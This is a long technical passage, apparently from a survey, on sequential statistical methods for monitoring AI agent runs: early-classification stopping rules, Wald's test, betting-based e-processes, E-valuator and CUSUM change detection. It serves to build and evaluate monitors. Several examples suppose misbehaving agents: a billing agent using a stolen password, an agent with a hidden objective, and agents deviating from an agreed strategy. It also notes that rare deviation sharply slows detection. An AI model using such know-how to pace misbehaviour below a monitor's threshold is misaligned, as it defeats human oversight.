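Suppose past runs show that the next step will raise the risk to 0.80 in 40% of such cases and lower it to 0.05 in the other 60%. The average is still 0.35, as calibration requires. The monitor would raise an alarm at 0.80, with an expected loss of 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, and stay silent at 0.05, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. Waiting therefore lowers the expected loss from mistakes from 0.65 to 0.20, and is better if one step of delay adds a loss of less than 0.45. If the agent's next step might delete a database, the loss from delay could easily be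 greater than that, and the monitor should raise the alarm at once.

ECONOMY, a family of rules from Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, extends this comparison to every later step. The most elaborate version works as follows:

1. At each step, sort the training series into K bands of equal size according to the classifier's score.
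2. Count how often series in one band move to each of the others at the next step.
3. Work out the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes in each band.
4. For a new series, find its current band, project the bands forward, and add the cost of delay to the expected cost of mistakes at each later step.
5. Stop if no later step is cheaper than the present one. Otherwise read another measurement and repeat from step 4.

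In an example with five bands, a series in the second-lowest band has probabilities of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 of being in each band one step later. Multiplying tables of such probabilities gives forecasts for two or more steps ahead. The method still undervalues waiting slightly, because it calculates the value of stopping at each future step as if that decision were fixed in advance, when the program can decide again at each step before then.

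CALIMERA, which Bilski and Jastrzebska published in 2023, trains a regression model to predict how much the program could gain by stopping later. The program stops when the model predicts no further gain.

### Learning when to look

The rules above work with any classifier. In *Stop&Hop*, Hartvigsen, Gerych and colleagues (2022) train the classifier and the stopping rule together. A small network takes the series so far and outputs either stop or wait. If the output is wait, another network sets the time until the next check, which is the hop. The system is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct class and −1 for a wrong one. An adjustable penalty on waiting makes it stop earlier.

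Hartvigsen and colleagues tested Stop&Hop on predicting death from the records of 4,000 intensive-care patients and on detecting walking or running from phone motion data. At most average stopping times, its AUROC was higher than that of a similar network with a plain probability threshold. They also built artificial series in which the decisive signal arrived at a known time, either early or late, and Stop&Hop's stopping times matched the signal times almost perfectly.

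Hops could save money when each check requires a call to a large language model. They are better suited to a monitor that reads logs than to one that has to approve every action, since an agent can do a lot of damage during a hop.

### How the plain threshold compares

Researchers have often published a new stopping rule together with a new classifier, so a better result could come from either. In their 2024 benchmark, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Renault and colleagues tested every rule with the same calibrated classifier. They penalized each rule by α for a wrong classification plus (1 − α) times the fraction of the series read, and repeated the test with values of α from 0 to 1. They left out methods that train the classifier and stopping rule as one system.

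ECONOMY, CALIMERA, Mori's rule and the plain threshold did best on 77 standard datasets at almost every value of α, while TEASER and ECEC did worse. At seven out of ten values of α, most of the rules did worse than the trivial policies of always answering at once and always waiting for the end.

Renault and colleagues then tested penalties closer to those that apply to a monitor. The penalty for missing an anomaly was 100 times that for a false alarm, the penalty for delay rose exponentially, and anomalies made up 20% of each dataset. This time ECONOMY did best overall. Mori's rule also did well, and the plain threshold came just outside the top three. The threshold did so well partly because the delay penalty only became large after about 60% of the series, and the threshold had usually triggered by then. It would not have that advantage with an agent that does its damage in the first few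 steps.

These results came from a newer collection of about 30 datasets. When Renault and colleagues applied the same costs to the 77 standard datasets, CALIMERA beat every other rule at every α. So the benchmark supports looking ahead when costs are very unequal, but doesn't show which method does it best. Without calibration, both CALIMERA and the plain threshold did significantly worse in a test at α = 0.8.

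By contrast, Akasiadis and colleagues tested six algorithms on 12 datasets and found TEASER and ECEC among the best for accuracy and earliness. But they compared combinations of classifier and stopping rule, did not measure mistakes and delay in the same unit, and did not include the plain threshold. The 2024 benchmark is better evidence about the stopping rules themselves because it used the same classifier for all of them. Anyone who proposes a complicated rule for AI monitoring should first show that it beats a tuned threshold on a calibrated score.

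### Runs of unknown length

Mori's rule needs the fraction t/T, but at step 9 nobody knows whether an agent will finish at step 12 or step 200. TEASER and ECEC also depend on T, though less visibly, because they use a separate classifier for each fraction of the full length. ECONOMY needs T as well, because it adds up costs until a known last step. A step limit is a poor substitute for T, because if the limit is 200 and the run ends at step 20, the fraction never exceeds 0.1.

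Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022), in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?*, adapt the rules to streams that have no end. Their program no longer classifies a whole series. It predicts whether a particular moment will belong to a failure, and the distance η from the present to that moment shrinks as time passes. In Mori's rule they replace t/T with

(η_max − η) / (η_max − η_min),

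where η_max is the greatest distance at which any warning sign could be visible, and η_min is the distance after which a prediction is useless. With η_max = 10 and η_min = 0, the term is 0.6 when the moment in question is four steps away. A negative η_min allows for events that the program can recognise only afterwards, as with some computer attacks.

This version needs records of when past failures happened, which companies rarely have. It also assumes that the same warning signs will keep preceding the same failures, but an upgrade to the agent could suddenly change that.

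### A monitor never has to say "healthy"

A classifier has to output a class by the end of the series, but a monitor never has to raise an alarm. In the six-step run, the risk at step 1 is 0.10, so the probability of "healthy" is 0.90. A classifier that stops when either class reaches 0.8 would output "healthy" at step 1 and miss the jump in risk to 0.82 at step 3. A monitor therefore has to apply the threshold to the risk alone and keep reading while the risk is below it.

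The 2024 benchmark applies a delay cost to every series, so a rule scores better if it recognises harmless series quickly. For a monitor, recognising a healthy run early saves little except some computation, because watching the run to the end does no harm. If delay has a cost of h per step in failing runs only, the expected cost per step at a risk of 0.35 is 0.35h, and the monitor in the earlier example should wait as long as h is below about 1.29. Renault and colleagues leave delay costs that depend on the true class to future work, so their ranking is only indirect evidence about monitors.

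### Harmless runs that begin like harmful ones

Wu and colleagues doubted in 2021 that early classification, as researchers usually define it, is a meaningful problem. After two decades of papers, they knew of no algorithm in real use. Their example is a program trained to recognise the spoken words "cat" and "dog" from their first sounds. In ordinary speech, it will also mistake "catalog" for "cat" and "dogmatic" for "dog". Correcting the result later does not help if somebody has already acted on it.

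They also point out that a program built to detect "lightweight" will react to the much more common word "light", and one built to detect "flower" will react to "flour". To show that such problems also occur outside speech, they took hand movements from GunPoint, a popular dataset in which actors either draw a gun or point a finger, and inserted them between long stretches of random data. TEASER produced thousands of false alarms for every true one.

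Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, replied that a trained system waits when a beginning is ambiguous. If "cat" often turns into "catalog", the system learns not to decide on "cat". That is correct if the training data include "catalog", but Wu and colleagues were criticising datasets that leave it out, and a classifier trained only on "cat" and "dog" would not learn to wait in case the word is "catalog".

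The objection applies fully to AI telemetry. In the billing example, the search for configuration files could be the start of either a harmless run or a failure. A company that keeps complete logs has at least recorded its harmless runs that begin like failures, and can train and calibrate on them in the proportions in which they occur. Benchmarks in which half the runs are failing, such as TrajAD's data and PreAct-Bench, contain far fewer of these harmless runs per failure than a company would see.

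Deciding when to stop is harder when the telemetry does not distinguish acceptable actions from anomalous ones. For example, a login with a colleague's password looks the same in a log of tool calls whether or not the colleague gave permission. Waiting helps only if a later step reveals whether they did, so the monitor may need another source of telemetry.

Revoking an alarm is easier with an agent than Wu and colleagues assume it is in general. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, 2021) proposes rules that can reverse an early decision when new measurements arrive, including one that penalizes changing the decision. A paused agent produces no new steps, so the evidence would have to come from a reviewer or a more resource-intensive check. If the intervention is milder, such as withdrawing write access, the run continues and the monitor can restore access when the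 score falls. In the six-step run, the restriction would begin at step 3 and could end at step 4. The remaining problem is alarm fatigue, which Wu and colleagues stress. People who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously.

### Scores that depend on the future

Many standard datasets contain series normalised by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers depend on the whole series, so the first normalised value contains information about the last. Renault and colleagues cite a count in which 71% of the reference datasets have this flaw. A live system cannot normalise this way until the series is over.

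Wu and colleagues moved each GunPoint test recording up or down by a random amount, roughly equivalent to tilting the camera by up to 1.9 degrees. The accuracy of six algorithms, which had ranged from 86.7% to 95.3%, fell to between 58.7% and 71.3%.

In their reply, Achenchabe and colleagues accept that the leak casts doubt on some published results, and recommend dropping the normalised datasets from comparisons. They add that many methods, including Mori's rule and ECONOMY, do not require normalised data. Renault and colleagues later tested the effect by making normalised copies of 35 datasets. Most of the rules did slightly worse on the copies, so the leak did not inflate their results there. But each rule was trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rule works when live data shift, as in the GunPoint test.

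Text and tool calls do not need this kind of normalisation, but information about the future can enter a risk score in other ways. A researcher might divide the step number by the final length of the run, average a model's activations over a complete answer, or scale a training curve by its final value. A researcher can check for this by deleting everything after step t and recomputing the score for step t, which will change if the original score depended on later data.

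### Early by how much?

Wu and colleagues also question whether earlier answers are useful. One paper claimed to recognise abnormal heartbeats after 64% of the beat, but a beat lasts about half a second, so a doctor would hear of it only 0.18 seconds sooner. Achenchabe and colleagues reply that delay does almost no harm in that case, so a rule that weighs the harm of delay against the harm of errors would wait. They contrast this with starting up a power station to meet a peak in demand, where half an hour can be critical. For an AI monitor, the value of an earlier warning depends on the intervention, and one step of warning is enough if the monitor can block the next action.

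Some apparent earliness comes from how researchers cut up their data. In the GunPoint dataset, the informative part comes at the beginning, when the actors fumble to get the gun out of its holster. In the last second or two their hands mostly hang by their sides, so any sensible program can stop early. Agent runs can have similar padding. If an agent fails and then spends ten more steps tidying up and writing a summary, an alarm just before the tidying looks early relative to the end of the run, although it comes after the failure. Huang and colleagues measured PrefixGuard's lead times to the end of the run, so those times may include some of this padding.

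Wu and colleagues exempt early warnings from their criticism when the measured value itself is approaching a known limit. If a boiler can withstand 200 psi and the gauge reads 180, 181, 182, nobody has to guess the rest of a pattern. They say the same of counts, such as how often a chicken bathes in dust each day. Some AI telemetry is of this kind, including the number of refused requests in a run, the money an agent has spent, and the loss during training. A company that can name the limit in advance can monitor these numbers without solving the "catalog" problem.

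## Adding up evidence over several steps

One suspicious step is weak evidence of a problem, but several in the same run may justify an alarm. With likelihood ratios, unlike ECEC's confidence formula, a reassuring step can cancel part of the evidence from a suspicious one. Likelihood ratios are simplest to use when a run is either failing or healthy throughout, as when an agent pursues a hidden objective from its first action, because every step is then evidence about the same question. Detecting behaviour that starts midway requires the tests in the next section.

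### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose a low-compute classifier examines each step by itself and flags 5% of steps in healthy runs and 40% in failing ones. Suppose also that, within either kind of run, a flag at one step doesn't change the chance of a flag at the next. A flag is then 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as probable in a failing run as in a healthy one. An unflagged step has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so it is mild evidence that the run is healthy.

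Because the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio of the whole prefix is the product

Λ_t = L_1 × L_2 × … × L_t,

where L_k is 8 if step k has a flag and 0.63 if it has none. For example:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Λ_t | 8 | 5.1 | 40 | 26 | 16 | 129 |

One flag outweighs four unflagged steps but not five.

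To turn Λ_t into a risk, the monitor multiplies it by the odds of failure before the run began. If 1% of runs fail, those odds are 1 to 99. Two flags in a row give a likelihood ratio of 64, which raises the odds to 64 to 99. That is a risk of 39%, so the run is still more likely to be healthy than not.

### Wald's two limits

Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Under this test, the monitor raises an alarm when Λ_t reaches an upper limit A, clears the run when Λ_t falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise reads another step.

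The limits follow from the error rates the company will accept. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the share of failing runs that the monitor clears by mistake, so that recall is 1 − β. Now take all the possible records that end in an alarm. Each has a likelihood ratio of at least A, so it is at least A times as probable in a failing run as in a healthy one. Failing runs produce these records with a total probability of 1 − β, and healthy runs with a total probability of α. Hence 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument for records that end in clearance gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

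A = (1 − β)/α, B = β/(1 − α).

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is 90 and the lower limit is about 0.101. If a run starts with two flags in a row, Λ_t rises to 64, which is still below the upper limit. A third flag brings it to 512, which is above the limit. If a run starts with five unflagged steps, Λ_t falls to 0.1005, just low enough for the monitor to clear the run.

The equalities would be exact if Λ_t always landed on a limit, but a jump from 64 to 512 goes far past 90. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that because of this effect, called overshoot, Wald's limits guarantee neither error rate exactly. The false-alarm rate can be as high as α/(1 − β), which is 1.1% here, although the two error rates together never exceed α + β. In this example, overshoot makes the test more cautious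 than intended. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences of flags gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% and a miss rate of about 9.5%. A company that needs both guarantees can use the limits 1/α and β, though this makes the test slower.

### How fast the evidence grows

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that each flag adds ln 8 = 2.08 and each unflagged step subtracts 0.46. The average evidence per step in a failing run is

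D = 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.56.

In general, D is the average of ln(p_fail/p_healthy) over the observations that failing runs produce, where p_fail and p_healthy are the probabilities of an observation in failing and healthy runs. D is usually called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two kinds of run look identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

Dividing the total evidence needed by D gives the expected length of the test. Ignoring overshoot, a failing run needs about

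[(1 − β) ln A + β ln B] / D = 3.82/0.56 ≈ 7 steps.

The exact average is about 8.5, because the test has to wait for a whole flag even when it needs only a fraction of one.

Because the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α, a stricter false-alarm rate adds few steps. Lowering α from 1% to 0.1% adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the evidence needed, or about four steps. A weak classifier delays detection far more. If it flagged 10% of the steps in failing runs instead of 40%, flags would still be twice as common as in healthy runs, but D would fall to 0.02 and the expected number of steps would rise to about 185, which is longer than most agent tasks.

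### The fastest test on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any rule that makes no more errors of either kind than this test needs at least as many steps on average, in both failing and healthy runs. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald had designed the test in April 1943, and his own argument for its efficiency ignored overshoot. The 1948 proof accounted for overshoot.

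*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a more intuitive proof for a special case. A coin's probability of heads is either slightly above or slightly below one half, by the same known amount, and the task is to find out which. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by a fixed number and each tail divides it by that number, so with symmetric limits Wald's test stops when heads or tails leads by c tosses. The proof starts from an arbitrary stopping rule and gradually changes its stopping points until the rule matches Wald's. These changes increase a weighted sum of errors and tosses by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

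The coin example also shows why the limits stay constant. A lead of two heads after 100 tosses is as informative as two heads in two tosses, so the time already spent is no reason to stop. Mori's rule, however, can lower its threshold as a series goes on. Lowering it may still be sensible for a run that will soon end, because the theorem assumes that the test can always take another step.

The theorem also assumes that the steps are independent and follow the same distribution throughout the run, and that the monitor knows this distribution for both healthy and failing runs. It does not account for the quality of the flags, so a monitor that applies the best possible test to a poor classifier may still be slower than one that applies a crude rule to a good classifier.

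### When steps depend on one another

Risk scores from real monitors are rarely independent. A judge that reads the whole prefix at steps 8, 9 and 10 will see the billing agent's search for configuration files each time, and may flag all three steps because of it. Multiplying 8 × 8 × 8 then counts one event three times and triggers an alarm. If 5% of healthy runs contain such a search, the monitor interrupts at least 5% of healthy runs instead of 0.4%.

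The remedy is to ask how surprising each step is given everything before it:

L_t = p_fail(x_t | earlier steps) / p_healthy(x_t | earlier steps),

where x_t is the observation at step t. If a first flag makes the next two certain in both kinds of run, their ratios are 1 and the monitor counts the search once. The product of these conditional ratios is the correct likelihood ratio of the whole prefix, however strongly the steps depend on one another.

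The proof of optimality no longer holds after this change. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who proved an approximate version in 1981. Lai showed that the expected time of Wald's test approaches the shortest possible as both permitted error rates approach zero, provided that the average evidence per step settles quickly enough to a constant. The expected time in a failing run is then about |ln α|/D. In the flag example this gives 8.3 steps, close to the exact 8.5, although the agreement is partly luck because the formula ignores both overshoot and the failing runs that the monitor clears. An agent run of 20 steps may also end before its average evidence per step has settled.

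The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the two distributions. A company would need the probability of every observation after every possible history, for both failing and healthy runs. At best it has some labelled runs, often from an older version of the agent.

### Betting against a healthy run

A newer approach needs less knowledge for its guarantee. Imagine a bettor who starts with £1 and bets, step by step, that the run is not healthy. In the flag example, a flag multiplies the bettor's money by 8 and an unflagged step multiplies it by 0.63. In a healthy run the average multiplier is

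0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the bettor does not gain on average. In a failing run the average multiplier is about 3.6.

The bettor's wealth in such a game is an e-process, which means that it never goes below zero and that, if the run is healthy, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor chooses to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to test AI systems on cases an auditor picks as the audit goes along. They treat the likelihood ratio as the simplest example.

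Ville's inequality limits how often such a bettor can get rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α | healthy run) ≤ α.

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching £100. If this happened in more than 1% of healthy runs, the average final wealth would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however long the run lasts. This avoids the problem that Mori's rule and ECONOMY have with runs of unknown length. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection, and Zhou and colleagues note that somebody who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

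The betting method needs no lower limit, which suits a monitor that never has to declare a run healthy. Wald's two-sided test would declare 7.8% of failing runs healthy because their first five steps happen to have no flags. With only an upper limit of 100, the monitor keeps watching, and in a 20-step run it raises an alarm in about 92% of failing runs and 0.4% of healthy ones. Raising an alarm at the first flag would interrupt 64% of healthy runs.

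Because the wealth can overshoot 100, the test still raises fewer false alarms than permitted, and Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use the remainder. After two flags in a row the wealth is 64, so the next flag needs to multiply it only by 1.56 to reach 100. Lowering the multiplier for a flag from 8 to 1.56 allows the multiplier for an unflagged step to rise from 0.63 to 0.97 while keeping the bet fair, since 0.05 × 1.56 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 1. An unflagged step then reduces the wealth by only 3%. The modified test never raises its alarm later than the original and sometimes raises it earlier.

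### What happens when the odds are wrong

The guarantee depends only on the healthy distribution. If the company is wrong about failing runs, the bet is still fair in healthy ones and the false-alarm rate stays below α, but the alarm may come late or never. If the classifier flags 15% of steps in failing runs instead of the assumed 40%, the bettor loses an average of 0.08 in log wealth per step, even though flags are three times as common as in healthy runs. The bettor breaks even when the classifier flags about 18% of steps.

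Being wrong about the flag rate in healthy runs is worse. If an update to the agent doubles the share of flagged steps in healthy runs from 5% to 10%, the average multiplier rises from 1 to 1.37. The monitor then interrupts 4.3% of healthy 20-step runs, over four times the guaranteed maximum. Someone has to check the flag rate on recent healthy runs to notice the error, because it can't be detected from the wealth alone.

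### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting idea to agents. The method takes the scores that any verifier gives an agent's steps and estimates how many times more probable the whole sequence of scores is in a failing run (one whose final answer is wrong) than in a successful one.

Estimating two probability distributions over sequences of scores would be hard, so E-valuator estimates their ratio directly:

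1. For each step t, train a classifier to predict from all scores up to t whether the run will succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues use logistic regression, a weighted sum of the scores that a fixed formula converts into a probability.
2. For a new run, take the predicted probability of success, g_t.
3. Convert it to a likelihood ratio using the overall share s of successful runs:

M_t = [(1 − g_t)/g_t] × [s/(1 − s)].

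If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. Since each classifier receives all the scores so far, the method does not have to assume that steps are independent. The classifier for step 10 trains only on runs that lasted at least 10 steps, while s comes from all runs, so M_t also includes the evidence from a run's length.

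If M_t were exact, no other e-process based on the same verifier scores would have higher expected log wealth in failing runs. A different verifier could allow wealth to grow much faster.

The base rate in the formula corrects the easy mistake of treating a cutoff on raw scores as the share of successful runs that will be stopped. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.005 chance of success and the other 1% a 0.5 chance. Stopping every run with a score below 0.01 stops half of the successful runs, not 1%, because successes are so rare that half occur among the runs with low scores.

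They tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents:

| Dataset | Subject | Agent | Verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | .602 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | .692 |
| AIME | Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | .624 |
| HotpotQA | General questions | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | .654 |
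| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | .700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mixed questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | .592 |

Aviary and OctoTools call tools, while Claude Sonnet 4 reasons step by step. A process-reward model is trained to judge individual reasoning steps. The verifiers are weak (an AUROC of .5 is no better than chance), so the datasets are a good test of whether adding up poor scores helps.

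At a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the results on HotpotQA were:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, limit close to 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores with E-valuator's threshold procedure | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two stayed within the permitted 40%. Across all six datasets and all permitted rates, E-valuator had the highest or joint-highest recall among the rules that stayed within the permitted rate. In the table, however, E-valuator raised false alarms in 31% of successful runs and its nearest rival in only 12%, so some of the difference in recall comes from E-valuator using more of the permitted false alarms. A fairer comparison would give both rules the same actual false-alarm rate.

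E-valuator was also faster. On MATH, at a permitted rate of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average in failing runs, while the other rules took at least 6.8. But many of its alarms on MATH came right after the first step. In those runs it hardly added up evidence, and it may just have detected problems that were too hard for the agent.

### How many tokens early stopping saves

Stopping a failing run early saves tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs. Sadhuka and colleagues report that E-valuator kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset. Their detailed figures for MATH are less impressive, with the agent's accuracy falling from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original, using 84% of the tokens. The raw, recalibrated and separately thresholded scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

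Cancelling a random 14% of tasks before they start would keep about 86% of the accuracy and use 86% of the tokens. E-valuator's saving on MATH is only two percentage points better than this baseline, and the other rules do worse than it because they stop runs so late. The headline result is a larger gain of ten points. In either case, a company has to decide whether saving the tokens justifies losing some correct answers.

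### What estimation does to the guarantee

Ville's inequality holds for M_t only if the ratio is exact. An estimated ratio may have an average multiplier above 1 in successful runs, like the bet whose flag rate had doubled, and the limit 1/α then no longer bounds the false-alarm rate. One of the comparison rules uses the estimated ratio with a limit of 1/α at every step except the last, where it draws a lower limit at random to catch a few more failures. With exact ratios, its false-alarm rate would never exceed α. With estimated ratios, the rate exceeded α on four of the six datasets, all except MedQA and GSM8k. The 41% on HotpotQA was only slightly above α.

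E-valuator therefore replaces 1/α with a threshold computed from a separate set of successful runs, the calibration runs. The section on setting thresholds covers this procedure and an independent comparison with plain thresholds. The new threshold restores a guarantee on false alarms, but this guarantee comes from the calibration runs and would hold for any score. The betting theory still explains why M_t should be a good score to threshold, but it no longer limits the false alarms.

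Short runs need only a modest amount of labelled data. On MATH, a few hundred labelled runs were enough, though results were noisier with 100. Replacing logistic regression with another standard classifier made little difference. Long runs would be harder, since an agent task of 200 steps needs 200 classifiers and few past runs may have lasted long enough to train the later ones. E-valuator keeps using its last classifier after the last step for which the training data contain both outcomes.

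### Agents that depart from an agreed strategy

The healthy distribution is sometimes known because somebody has specified how the agents should act. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) build e-processes for this case, using games in which several agents repeatedly choose actions.

Their first test needs no knowledge of the agents' strategies, only of the payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain on average by switching to another action alone. For each player and each alternative action, the monitor makes a bet that multiplies its wealth by

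1 − λX

after every round. X is the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have brought, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. If the player got 0.5 and could have had 0.7, then X = −0.2, and a stake of 0.2 multiplies the wealth by 1.04. In equilibrium no alternative pays more on average, so none of these bets can grow on average.

Many bets are running at once, and any of them might succeed by luck. Gauthier and colleagues therefore raise the limit from 1/α to m/α, where m is the total number of actions across all players. Two players with two actions each give m = 4, so the limit at α = 0.2 is 20. The best stake equals η, the average amount by which the profitable alternative beats the player's actual choices. Since the monitor doesn't know η, it spreads its money over all stakes between 0 and 1. The expected time to an alarm, with a limit of b, is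 then at most

12[ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)] / η².

With b = 20 and η = 0.2, the upper bound is about 1,900 rounds. With η = 0.033, roughly the value in the smallest experiment, it is about 90,000. The actual times may be much shorter, but the η² in the bound shows how quickly detection gets harder as deviations shrink.

The second test is closer to monitoring an AI agent. The monitor knows the policy an agent should follow, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, and has a guess at the policy of a deviating agent. After each action it multiplies its wealth by the likelihood ratio of that action. The expected time to an alarm is at most

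(ln b + C) / D,

where D is the average evidence per step, weighted by how often the deviating agent is in each situation, and C is the largest evidence a single action can provide. C allows for overshoot. In the flag example, with b = 100 and C = ln 8, the bound is 12 steps. Without C it would be 8.3, which is the least the average can be.

Gauthier and colleagues tried this in a small simulated football game, where an attacker was supposed to follow an equilibrium policy but used a more timid one for a fraction ε of its choices. The detection time grew as 1/ε², so an attacker that deviated half as often took four times as long to detect. The same pattern appeared in a predator-and-prey game, where the monitor did not know ε and split its bets among several guesses. An agent that misbehaves only occasionally therefore takes much longer to detect, even when the monitor knows exactly what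 proper behaviour looks like.

Several agents that deviate together are easier to detect. With 1,000 agents and α = 0.01, a single agent's wealth has to reach 100,000 to trigger an alarm. Gauthier and colleagues describe a rule that lowers this limit when many agents have high wealth, so that 500 agents would each need only 200. The guarantee changes from at most a 1% chance of accusing any innocent agent to an average of at most 1% innocent agents among those accused. If every agent is complying, the chance of any alarm is still at most 1%. Such a rule might have helped detect an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where no agent looked suspicious by itself, provided that each agent's record contained at least some evidence.

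The experiments used only simple games, and both tests need information that companies rarely have. The first requires the payoffs of actions that nobody took. The second requires the agent's proper policy as a list of probabilities, and nobody has written such a list for a language-model agent with free access to a company's computers.

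## Detecting a change that can begin at any step

Wald's test and the betting method both assume that a run is either failing or healthy from its first step, but many failures start later. The billing agent does ordinary work for eight steps before it uses the stolen password, and a customer-service model may answer properly for months until an update changes its behaviour. The monitor therefore has to detect a change that could begin at any step.

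### Why a running total reacts late

Suppose the classifier from the previous section flags 5% of an agent's steps before it starts to misbehave and 40% afterwards. As before, a flag adds 2.08 to the evidence of failure and an unflagged step subtracts 0.46. Each healthy step lowers the running total by 0.33 on average, so after 100 healthy steps the total is about −33. After the onset, the total rises by D ≈ 0.56 per step on average, so it takes about 60 steps to return to zero. After 1,000 healthy steps it would take about 600, so this monitor's detection delay grows with the length of the healthy period.

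### Page's CUSUM

Page's method of 1954 solves the problem with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, that cannot fall below zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the algorithm, which takes four steps:

1. Start with W = 0.
2. After each step of the run, add the logarithm of that step's likelihood ratio to W.
3. If W is now negative, set it to zero.
4. If W has reached the limit h, raise an alarm. Otherwise go back to 2.

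The formula is W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln L_t). W_t is the largest amount of evidence in any stretch of steps ending at step t, so the algorithm in effect tests every possible onset at once.

In this example the onset is step 17 and the limit is h = ln 1000 = 6.91:

| Step | Flag | Running total | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | no | −4.60 | 0 |
| 11 | yes | −2.52 | 2.08 |
| 12–16 | no | −4.81 | 0 |
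| 17 (onset) | yes | −2.73 | 2.08 |
| 18 | no | −3.19 | 1.62 |
| 19 | yes | −1.11 | 3.70 |
| 20 | no | −1.57 | 3.24 |
| 21 | no | −2.03 | 2.78 |
| 22 | yes | 0.05 | 4.86 |
| 23 | yes | 2.13 | 6.94, alarm |

The flag at step 11 is a mistake, and the next five steps, all unflagged, cancel it. CUSUM raises the alarm at step 23, a delay of six steps. At that step the running total is only 2.13, and it would need at least three more flags to reach the same limit.

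### What a rarer false alarm costs

CUSUM will raise a false alarm sooner or later in any healthy run that goes on long enough, so its usual measure of error is the mean time between false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that he analysed CUSUM by means of one-sided tests. In a simple version of the argument, a new test begins whenever W is at zero. By Ville's inequality, a healthy run takes any one of these tests up to h with a probability of at most e^−h. On average, at least e^h tests have to start before one of them ends in a false alarm, and each lasts at least one step. Hence

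mean time to a false alarm ≥ e^h, delay ≈ h/D.

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For the flag example:

| False alarms, at most one per | Limit h | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 steps | 6.9 | 12 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 9.2 | 17 steps |
| 1,000,000 steps | 13.8 | 25 steps |

Doubling the time between false alarms adds only about 1.2 steps (ln 2/0.56) to the detection delay. A weak classifier delays the alarm far more, as in Wald's test.

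The bound on false alarms overstates their frequency. For h = ln 1000, summing the probabilities of all possible sequences of flags gives a delay close to the formula's, but only one false alarm in about 7,000 steps, partly because W tends to overshoot the limit. A company that can accept one false alarm in 1,000 steps could lower h and get its alarms about three steps sooner.

### Lorden's and Shiryaev's versions of the problem

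Lorden's 1971 formulation assumes nothing about when the change comes. Among detectors with a mean time between false alarms of at least γ, the best has the shortest mean delay in the worst case, taken over every possible onset and every possible healthy record before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is an onset when W is zero, because any evidence left over from earlier flags would bring the alarm sooner. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay as γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. Both results require independent steps, but Tartakovsky and colleagues note that Lai extended Lorden's result to dependent steps in 1998.

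Albert Shiryaev's version, from the 1960s, starts with a prior on the onset. In the standard case, an agent that is still healthy has the same probability ρ of changing at each step. The monitor keeps track of p, the probability that the change has already happened. Before each observation it allows for a change at that step, and then it applies the likelihood ratio L:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ, new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

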